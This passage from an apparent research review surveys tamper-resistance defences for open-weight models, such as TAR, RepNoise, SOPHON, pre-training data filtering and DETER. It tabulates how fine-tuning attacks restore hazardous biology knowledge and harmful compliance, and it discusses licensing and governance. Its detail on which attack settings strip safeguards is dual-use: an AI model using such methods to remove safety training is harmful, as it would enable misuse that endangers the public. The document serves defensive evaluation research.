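The RMU and TAR models perform similarly before an attack. Afterwards, the RMU model recovered nearly all its biosecurity knowledge, while the TAR model scored ten points above chance. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR model stayed within four points of chance. The biosecurity result is the most informative of the three because the unprotected model scored much higher in that subject, which left more knowledge to recover.

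These are averages, and an attacker needs only one method that works. Most of the attacks on the biosecurity model left it near chance, so a few must have recovered well over 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied for LoRA and for some learning rates that the simulation had not included. The attacks were also fairly similar to the simulated ones. None of the 26 used a learning rate above 4 × 10⁻⁵, the higher of the two rates used in training, and two trained only on harmless data.

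TAR's resistance to an attack can depend heavily on whether the defender simulated that kind of attack during training. An earlier version did not simulate attacks that use harmless and hazardous data in separate phases, and such an attack raised accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the simulation, that figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that a defender can patch weaknesses one by one, but the developer can do this only before releasing the model.

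TAR needs both of its phases. The first phase alone, random mapping, lowered biosecurity accuracy to 27.3%, but attacks raised it to 61.6%. The second phase alone gave 35.5% after attack, almost exactly the full method's result, but the model scored 47.3% before any attack. The second phase therefore provides nearly all the resistance, and the first removes knowledge that an attacker could otherwise get from the model as released.

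### MLAC and SOPHON on a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their MLAC diverged in training until they capped the loss at the maximum entropy. Their SOPHON kept the original's two alternating loops and used inverse cross-entropy.

| Subject and defence | General knowledge | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
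|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, MLAC | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| Biosecurity, SOPHON | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Chemical security, MLAC | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| Chemical security, SOPHON | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Cybersecurity, MLAC | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
| Cybersecurity, SOPHON | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |

SOPHON left general knowledge at or near chance, so despite its excellent scores after attack, there was no useful model left to protect. MLAC did better, giving real resistance in chemistry and cybersecurity and some in biosecurity, where RMU had given almost none. But it lowered general knowledge by between 18 and 32 points.

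MLAC's partial success suggests that simulated fine-tuning carries over to language models and that the details of the loss matter a great deal. Neither the simulation nor the choice of loss was enough by itself. Another baseline, which maximized entropy on hazardous text without simulating any attack, still had 65.8% biosecurity accuracy after fine-tuning.

The comparison is less fair to SOPHON. Deng and colleagues offered two losses for classifiers. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted only one of them, leaving out the uniform loss, which resembles their own entropy loss. Developers of a new method also have less reason to tune competing methods than their own, although Tamirisa and colleagues report tuning SOPHON heavily.

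### The cost to ordinary users

TAR lowered general knowledge by 12.6 points in the biosecurity case, 11.7 in chemistry and 7.5 in cybersecurity, a large loss for a developer whose model competes with others on such tests. The defender can reduce this loss by giving tamper resistance less weight. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and its WMDP accuracy after attack was 39.9%. The higher setting added five points of resistance but lowered general knowledge by nearly eight, so many developers would probably prefer the lower one.

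To test trainability, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model improved from 58.6% to 62.8%. So a TAR model can still learn something harmless. But the test doesn't meet the trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which requires comparing a defended model with an undefended one. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain was new learning rather than recovery of knowledge that TAR had damaged. The learning rate was also only a tenth of the lower rate in the simulated attacks.

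When TAR kept WMDP accuracy low after an attack, general accuracy was low too, so the attack had damaged the whole model. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, since preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's problem. But they acknowledge that an honest user whose data accidentally includes hazardous material could also end up with a poor model. A hospital fine-tuning on medical papers, for example, would first have to remove any about dangerous viruses. This loss of general ability is closer to self-destruction than to immunization in the sense that Rosati and colleagues preferred.

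A damaged model does badly on any multiple-choice test, so a WMDP score near 25% after an attack doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge in particular is gone. That may not matter to the defender as long as the model is useless, but it would matter if the attacker could repair the model's general abilities and recover the knowledge along with them.

### Protecting refusals

TAR can also protect a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model that gave every word the same probability could not refuse anything, so Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the entropy loss with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. After each simulated attack, the outer loop updates the weights so that the attacked model still prefers the refusal to the harmful answer.

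They then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions, using five different settings. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that work:

| Defence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% |
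| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR did best after fine-tuning, but nearly two-thirds of the jailbreaks still worked (61.7% in the paper's text, 63.9% in its table). Before fine-tuning, it was the worst of the four. It also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. A developer would accept a less capable and less safe model for a modest advantage after an attack.

Representation rerouting, which pushes the internal states for harmful requests away from their original direction, was by far the best defence before fine-tuning and the worst after it. This shows that resistance to jailbreaks is a poor predictor of resistance to tampering. The RepNoise figure is also far from the near-complete protection that Rosati and colleagues had reported, although the harmful data was different and RepNoise had already failed on unfamiliar datasets. The comparison is only approximate because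 their model was based on Llama-2-7B and TAR's on Llama-3-8B.

TAR may have done worse on refusals because it was trained for 100 rounds instead of 750, with a much smaller weight on tamper resistance. Refusals are probably also harder to protect. A defender can remove knowledge of virology and leave most other knowledge intact, but a model complies with harmful requests using the same ability to follow instructions that makes it helpful.

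### Admitted weaknesses and a corrected release

Tamirisa and colleagues present TAR as a way to raise an attacker's initial costs, and they expect that someone will eventually bypass it. The only weight-modifying attack they tested was supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains on examples of the desired output. They also expect the simulated attacks to be expensive for models with more than eight billion weights, which was already small for an open-weight model in 2024.

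These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the first release, the supposedly harmless data for the retain loss contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which left the model open to extraction by prompting. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed this weakness by cleaning the data and training new models.

The second fault was in the test attacks. An error in a software library caused them to present their data in orders that had already occurred during TAR's training. After the error was fixed, the biosecurity model still resisted five repeated attacks, each with a different order, for 500 steps. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the outcome depended on the order. The protection was therefore dependable only for about the length of the standard test attack. Even that depends on the attacker's settings, since Rosati and colleagues later restored the hazardous knowledge in far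 fewer steps at most of the learning rates they tried.

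## How long resistance to fine-tuning lasts

The durability of a safeguard depends on the attacker's budget and on what counts as a successful attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can remove it only with much more difficulty. They compare this to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 is certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but not a longer attack or better tools.

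### Three standards

Researchers have judged protected models by at least three standards:

- From scratch: fine-tuning the protected model gives an attacker no better result than training a new network.
- Fixed length: accuracy on the restricted task is still near chance after a set number of fine-tuning steps.
- Affordability: no attack within the attacker's means restores the ability.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing model met the from-scratch standard, because it learned to identify gender no better than a random network did. But the random network did better than chance, and so did the protected model, which means it would fail the fixed-length standard. The biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues protected with TAR largely met the fixed-length standard, staying near chance through most of their 500-step attacks.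 But it fails the from-scratch standard by a wide margin, because some 1,000-step attacks succeeded, and 1,000 steps take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pre-train such a model.

The from-scratch standard is the hardest of the three to meet for hazardous knowledge in a large language model, because starting from scratch means repeating the pre-training. What counts as affordable depends on the attacker. A recovery that costs $5,000 would deter most hobbyists but not a company.

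### Repeating the original tests

Qi and colleagues retested the released RepNoise and TAR models using only fine-tuning attacks, which both models had been claimed to resist. They first repeated the original attacks with almost no changes. For RepNoise, they shuffled the training data, which the original tests had always presented in the same order, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original paper, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

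The TAR results changed just as much. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama model. The published figures lay within the range they observed, so the original papers had reported real runs that happened to favor the defenses.

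Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem in an appendix to *Representation Noising*. Their defence held for three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed, but failed within one pass with another seed at the same learning rate.

Other small changes also affected the conclusions. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original papers' custom training code with a widely used public library, the attacks succeeded more consistently. A slight change to the training schedule made one unreliable attack on TAR succeed every time. They found that in the failed attacks, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and the updates seem to have wrecked the model. When training stayed stable, the model largely recovered the knowledge. TAR may therefore depend partly on the kind of breakdown that SpecDef causes deliberately.

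Scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. The first TAR model scored near chance when the tester looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the chat format the model was built for and read its full answers. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

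RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues tested whether they do by fine-tuning on data that should not contain any. If the ability returns anyway, the model probably never lost it. Fine-tuning on one hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely recovered its hazardous knowledge after training on biology texts whose content it was supposed to retain. The TAR result is less conclusive because Tamirisa and colleagues later found hazardous material in their original collection of supposedly harmless text, so the model may have learned some of that knowledge anew.

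Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. The first version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Two used LoRA and broke the defence, but the mean gave these failures little weight.

They advise developers to say which modifications a safeguard should withstand, design attacks against that particular safeguard, repeat the attacks with different random seeds, and report the worst case. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, had a similar history. For years, leading conferences published defences that other researchers then broke with slightly adapted attacks.

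### One attack on ten safeguards

Rosati and colleagues ran a broader comparison in the 2026 paper that introduced SpecDef. They tested ten earlier safeguards by trying to restore hazardous biology knowledge to the protected models with ordinary fine-tuning, using up to five learning rates and three runs each. An attack succeeded if accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60% within about 510 steps. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. ELM is the unlearning method to which they later added SpecDef.

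| Safeguard | Accuracy before attack | Steps needed at the four higher learning rates | Result at the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 10–30 | Succeeded after 93 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20–33 | Succeeded after 120 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23–40 | 55.8% after 510 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30–40 | 46.8% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66–126 | 30.7% after 510 steps |

TAR was the most durable method in the table. Undoing it took two to three times as many steps as undoing RMU. It resisted fine-tuning completely at the lowest learning rate, but an attacker would use a higher one.

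The result was similar for image models. IMMA reduced the nudity an attacker could restore to an image generator from 311 detections to 128 on average, but the generator had produced only 59 before the attack. A painter's style that IMMA was meant to block returned within ten epochs.

### The newest benchmarks

*TamperBench* cites a review in which Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that even the best safeguards last only a few hundred when others test them. The benchmark is meant to standardize testing. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine types of tampering, including some harmless fine-tuning, and an automatic search tries 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering type. It measures refusals rather than hazardous knowledge, rating answers to harmful requests from 0 (no useful help) to 1.

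An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this rule, the search can pick models that comply with every request but score poorly on general knowledge. One such model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the rule, the worst attack on each model scored above 0.74. The released TAR model did slightly better than the undefended one, scoring 0.12 lower under its worst attack. However, its general score before any attack was about 18%, against 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The benchmark's developers also applied seven defences to three models themselves. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven defences withstood the full set of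 attacks while keeping the model useful.

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measure a model's resistance throughout an attack, not just at the end. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Every 100 steps, they multiply the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general ones, and they combine the products into one score for the whole attack. TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models, while an ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 0.316.

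TAR's low score reflects a loss of general ability. Its average error rate on the hazardous questions was about 92%, whereas guessing would give 75%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. The test has only 100 questions per benchmark, and the ranking weights general ability so heavily that a model without any special protection came first. The ranking is still a useful check on claims of resistance, because a model that has lost its general ability can't score well.

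### The value of added cost

Defenders can reply that they never promised an unbreakable model. Tamirisa and colleagues present TAR as a way to make attacks take more resources, and they conclude that progress on tamper resistance is "tractable". Qi and colleagues agree that a safeguard can be worth having even if it only prevents accidental damage.

*TamperBench* offers some support for this. It tuned two defences specifically against a much weaker attack, which used few training steps and very little harmful data. Booster lowered one model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR lowered another model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength attack, models with the same tuned defences still scored 0.82 or more.

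Making a safeguard harder to remove does much less against deliberate misuse, partly because only one person has to remove it. Once that person puts an "uncensored" version of the model online, other users need neither the skill nor the computing time to do it themselves.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

All the safeguards discussed so far start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material or could easily learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the material out of the model from the start. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of the filtered text.

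The filter works in two stages. The first searches for terms from a list that a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. The others go to a small classifier that sorts them by topic. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

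O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards in the same study. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train and had done poorly in earlier tests.

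Rosati and colleagues also tested the strictly filtered model and found it less resistant. At one learning rate it was still below 60% after 510 steps, but at a higher one it passed 60% after 126. The two papers define success differently. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered version only until it reached 50% on these questions, so passing 60% meant learning more than the filter had removed. Still, 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000, which shows how much measured durability depends on the test.

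Even 10,000 steps isn't much by the affordability standard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. The model also fails the from-scratch standard, because the attack needs only about 1/1,800 of the text used in pre-training. But the cost estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens on biological threats may be harder than paying for the computation.

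Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers of such models often leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins about the same. The gap grew with model size, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed it. For the largest model, with three billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be far higher to deter anyone with a research budget.

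A method from November 2026 combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to bring the model's loss on such text down to that of an unfiltered model:

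| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, the attack had to be about 20 times as long against suppression as against filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. The result is surprising for such a simple technique, because raising the loss on harmful text after pre-training had given RepNoise little protection without its noise term. Suppression had small side effects on general text but noticeable ones in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The attack was still short, since two million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the number used in pre-training. Nobody has tested whether the advantage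 keeps growing in models large enough to be dangerous.

Another approach trains the model to store the unwanted knowledge in a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), fine-tuning restored some of the deleted biology knowledge quickly and the rest slowly. That difference remained in a comparison with filtered models of equal general ability.

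O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering didn't stop their models from using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Circuit breaking, the group of methods that includes representation rerouting, helped against this. But no defence they tested, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already finished pre-training, and it doesn't teach a model to refuse anything.

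Mild filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology.

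### Measuring the worst case before release

A developer who can't prevent harmful fine-tuning can at least find out what it would produce. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) remove a model's safeguards and compare the result with the original. They score each version by multiplying its accuracy on the WMDP questions by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores. For example, a model that gets 70% of the questions right but complies with only 5% of requests scores 0.035. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.63, a gap of 0.595.

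In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with model size, because larger models have more knowledge that safeguards can make them refuse to share. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models after removing the safeguards.

OpenAI published such a test of gpt-oss the following month. Wallace and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker than the papers on tamper resistance do, one with expert staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and in cybersecurity.

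OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already did about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

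This kind of test is more informative than a count of fine-tuning steps because it doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. But it supports a release only while the model is too weak to be dangerous after the best available fine-tuning. The comparison with existing open models is a less reliable basis for a decision, because small increases can accumulate over a series of releases. The result can also go out of date if attackers later get better training methods or tools.

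## Protecting an owner's property and preventing public harm compared

How strong a protection must be depends on its purpose. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, which is far too small a barrier to protect the public from a biological weapon. But a company that licenses its model to businesses might be satisfied with a barrier of that size, because many customers would rather pay for a wider licence than retrain the model and risk a lawsuit.

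### What the researchers set out to protect

Wang and colleagues presented NTL as a way to protect intellectual property. They added that restricting a model to authorized data "goes far beyond IP protection", because it could control how people use machine learning in general.

Henderson and colleagues were concerned about dual use, meaning that a general model makes harmful systems cheaper to build as well as beneficial ones. They were also concerned about release policy, because governments and companies relied mainly on export controls and restricted access, which are hard to apply to general-purpose models. For example, a 2020 American export rule covers software for analysing geospatial images if it meets four detailed criteria, including a graphical interface for identifying objects. The rule does not cover CLIP, a general model of images and text, although someone had already shown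 how to adapt CLIP to satellite pictures with open-source software. Henderson and colleagues thought that regulators might turn to restricting access if people kept misusing open models, and they wanted to give regulators another option.

Tamirisa and colleagues had a similar aim for open-weight language models, but they also mention developers' legal liability. Tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer could be liable if its model is easy to customize for causing serious harm. TAR therefore protects the developer's private interest as well as the public.

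The two image methods differ in emphasis. Deng and colleagues wanted SOPHON to prevent uses such as inferring someone's sexual orientation, whereas *IMMA* groups "harmful/unauthorized content" together and counts copying an artist's style as malicious adaptation. The table compares the methods as their developers first described them.

| Method | Protects | Restricts | Restricted data known in advance? | Attacker may | Must preserve | Succeeds if |
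|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | The model's owner | Use on unauthorized data | Not always; source-only NTL needs none | Run the model on any data, or retrain it to erase a watermark | Accuracy on the source domain | The released model is close to guessing on other data |
| Self-destructing models | People whom a harmful use would hurt | A harmful task | Yes, with labels | Pick the best of many fine-tuning procedures, with few examples | Performance on the desired task | Fine-tuning works no better than starting from random weights |
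| SOPHON | People whom a harmful use would hurt | A domain linked to unethical use | Yes, from samples | Use any fine-tuning strategy | Performance on the original task | Fine-tuning takes at least as much effort as training from scratch |
| IMMA | Artists, people in photographs, the public | A concept, such as a style, a face or nudity | Yes, from sample pictures | Fine-tune with common methods such as LoRA or DreamBooth | The ability to learn other concepts | The attacker's pictures resemble the concept less than they otherwise would |
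| TAR | The public, and the developer as a possible defendant | Hazardous knowledge, or help with harmful requests | Yes, from related text | Change any weight, within a limited budget | General knowledge or conversational ability | The safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks |

### Customers and adversaries

The methods differ most in what the attacker may do. NTL's typical attacker is a customer who runs the model on data the owner hasn't authorized. Poor accuracy is enough to stop this customer, who will probably buy a working product instead. Someone who wants something that nobody is allowed to sell has more reason to retrain the model.

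Most later work on NTL still assumed a weak attacker. Of the eleven methods listed in Hong and colleagues' survey, only three were tested against fine-tuning on the blocked data in their original papers. These were SOPHON; ArchLock, which searches for network designs that adapt badly to other tasks; and non-transferable pruning, which Ding and colleagues designed to protect property even from someone who retrains the whole model. A weak attacker is plausible in some commercial settings, but an owner may also face a strong one, such as a rival company that has stolen a valuable model and can retrain all of it.

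Owners have an advantage in deciding what to block. A company that sells software for reading postcodes on envelopes knows what data its customers have paid to process, and with source-only NTL it can try to block use on other data without collecting examples of that data. The developer of a general model can't do this, because people value the model for uses that nobody listed in advance. Henderson and colleagues add that collecting examples of harmful uses may affect the well-being of the people who label them.

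### Separating domains and separating knowledge

Most methods for protecting an owner's property stop a network from doing its usual task on data that looks different. In nine of the eleven methods Hong and colleagues list, the permitted and blocked data have the same labels, so a seven on an envelope and a seven on a house are both labeled 7. The network can distinguish the two domains by their appearance, so it is fairly easy to push their representations apart. Zeng and Lu's version for text also relied on the domains being easy to distinguish, as fiction and telephone conversations are.

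Hazardous knowledge differs from permitted knowledge much more in content than in style. Hong and colleagues nevertheless argue that every existing NTL method could defend a language model against harmful fine-tuning if the developer treats safety-training data as the source domain and harmful data as the target. Their benchmark contains only images, so it doesn't test this claim.

The idea has some support. RepNoise and the first phase of TAR both alter a language model's representations of harmful text while largely preserving those of harmless text. They couldn't do this if the model represented the two identically. But they can separate harmful text from harmless text only to the extent that the texts differ. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give the example of a phishing email that looks the same as a harmless one. The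 phishing email is harmful because of the sender's purpose, which no representation of the text can contain.

Fine-tuning in one domain can also weaken safeguards in another. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on three sets of 300 harmful examples and then tested it with requests for harmful code. All three sets weakened its refusals, but a set of general harmful instructions did more damage on every test than the sets about code. A defence that treated harmful code as the target domain would not have trained against the most damaging set.

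That experiment concerned refusals. General harmful instructions presumably wouldn't teach a model virology it had never learned, so the boundaries between domains may matter more for knowledge than for refusals. The researchers' own defence, SafeHold, uses eight fixed safety probes to supervise the model during fine-tuning, whatever data the customer submits. It works only when the provider runs the training, so it can't protect downloaded weights.

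### What one failure costs

Suppose 1,000 people try to get round a model's protection, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. If each success costs the model's owner one licence fee, the owner expects to lose ten fees. If a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

Better protection might halve each person's chance of defeating it to 0.5%. The owner's expected loss would also halve, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be above 99%. Reducing that chance to about 1% would require stopping all but one in 100,000 attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that everyone who defeats the protection causes the harm. The second assumption is much too pessimistic for weapons, which take more than a model's advice to build, but the comparison between the owner and the public doesn't depend on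 the exact numbers.

For the same reason, an average over many attacks is more useful to an owner estimating lost revenue than to a developer guarding against a catastrophe. Qi and colleagues criticized the use of such an average to test TAR.

Some public harm accumulates with each misuse. Abusive pictures, for example, hurt more people the more often someone makes them, so a safeguard that prevents half of them does real good. Some property losses, on the other hand, come all at once, since a single customer who strips out the protection and posts the model online could destroy the market for it. How strong a safeguard needs to be therefore depends more on how many successful attacks it takes to do serious damage than on whether the interest it protects is public or private.

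Public safety also depends on what other developers release. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is openly available, because malicious users will switch to it. Self-destructing models have the same limitation. An owner can enforce its own licence whatever its competitors do, but a safeguard against public harm achieves little unless comparable open models have one too.

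### Contracts, courts and recall

An owner whose technical protection fails may still have a legal remedy, since business customers can be found and have assets to pay damages. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), companies that license open-weight models will probably comply with the developer's use policy because breaking it carries legal risk. A weak technical barrier can be enough when most users are inclined to obey the rules.

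The legal remedy is uncertain. Henderson, who also led the work on self-destructing models, and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. If so, there may be no copyright to license. A contract could still bind the person who accepted it, but not a third party who gets the model or its outputs from someone else. When they wrote in 2024, developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order.

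Many developers don't reserve the right to object. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence can't exclude any field of use, so if a developer adds a list of banned uses to such a licence, the two conflict, and the licence may well override the list.

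Courts can also act against public harm. Henderson and Lemley mention a suit by the San Francisco City Attorney against websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The suit was possible because the websites were visible and had owners. Like lawsuits usually do, it came after the harm. A court can award money for a lost licence fee, but it can't meaningfully compensate the public for an epidemic.

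A court also cannot retrieve every copy of a model. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Revocation ends the licensee's permission to use the model but does not stop a downloaded copy from working.

### Three cases that do not divide neatly

Wang and colleagues' paper on intellectual property describes a recommendation system that a company trains on adults' data and does not let teenagers use. The restriction could enforce the company's licensing terms or protect the teenagers. NTL is technically suited to this case because the task is the same for both groups and only the data differ.

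Non-transferable learning (NTL) succeeds when the model performs badly on the blocked data. A recommender that performs badly for a 15-year-old still recommends something, and unsuitable adult material would count as a success if the teenager didn't want it. This might protect the company's licence, but to protect the child, the system would have to decline to answer or offer a safe selection. The model might also perform badly for a 19-year-old whose habits resemble those of younger users, and neither the user nor the company might know why.

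Blocking gender identification could also hinder audits for discrimination. In their experiment, Henderson and colleagues blocked it to represent protecting people from a government that wants to single out a minority. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compiled the biographies, needed each person's gender, which they took from the pronouns, to find out whether automated recruiting treated men and women differently. An auditor whose texts had no pronouns might have to fine-tune a model to estimate gender, and a self-destructing model would be as hard for the auditor to fine-tune as for the government.

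It might even resist the auditor more than a government, because the experiment tested only attackers with little data. A small research group might have only that much, but a government with population records would have far more. Henderson and colleagues also warn that a state could look for another characteristic closely correlated with the one it cares about. Partial protection of this kind may hinder users with few resources most, whatever their purpose.

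Biology is the hardest of the three cases, because a team developing a vaccine and a team developing a weapon may both need to know what makes a virus more transmissible. TAR doesn't distinguish between them. It restricts expert knowledge close to the hazard, so legitimate researchers lose some of that knowledge by design. Tamirisa and colleagues' results don't show the size of that loss, because their measure of general ability leaves out the subjects that a biologist would miss most.

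A method from property protection might help here. Zeng and Lu gave paying members a small module that restored a model's accuracy on restricted text. A developer could try to build something similar for vetted laboratories and release only the protected model to everyone else. However, an owner whose module leaked would lose some revenue and could sue, whereas a leaked module for hazardous biology would remain in circulation for good. Letting the laboratories use an unrestricted model on the developer's servers would avoid that risk, but it would let the developer see their research.

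### Who decides what to restrict

In all five methods, the party that trains the model decides what to block. Henderson and colleagues say directly that "it is up to the model creator to determine those values". Deng and colleagues expect the defender to choose "well-recognized unethical applications", but this standard is more arbitrary than it sounds, since their own examples of unsafe images include political ones alongside sexual and violent ones. A government might welcome a model that can't learn to draw its leader, for example, while a satirist would object.

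Artists decide for themselves whether to protect their work with Glaze, but IMMA protects them only if the model's developer includes their style. The eight styles in IMMA's experiments included those of living illustrators as well as Van Gogh and Monet. Stopping a model from imitating a living illustrator may protect that person's income. It is less clear whom a block on Van Gogh's style would protect, and it would hinder a teacher preparing a lesson on him.

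A developer could use the same tools to serve its commercial interests in the name of safety. Henderson and Lemley report that many AI companies already use their terms to stop competitors from training models on their outputs. A company could go further and train its open-weight model to resist fine-tuning for any competing product. MLAC and SOPHON do not require the restricted task to be harmful, since the defender supplies the examples and the training treats harmful and harmless ones alike.

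Users would have less recourse against such a restriction than against a contract. A court may refuse to enforce a term that unlawfully limits competition, and Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons not to enforce many existing terms, including their effect on good-faith research. A restriction trained into the weights would block good-faith researchers along with everyone else. A model's licence could even allow fine-tuning for every purpose while its training prevents some of them. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislation distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than leave this to "private fiat". Legislation could also limit what developers may block, although it would adapt more slowly to new hazards.

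A more modest step would be to require developers to disclose which tasks they have blocked. Otherwise, someone whose fine-tuning fails on a protected model may waste weeks blaming their data or settings. Chae and colleagues want developers to document where a model's safety behaviour comes from, and a list of blocked tasks would fit in that document. Deng and colleagues already assume that the attacker may know about the protection, so a defence that meets their standard shouldn't depend on secrecy, even if the list would show attackers what to work on.

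## Whether the earlier work led to tamper-resistant training

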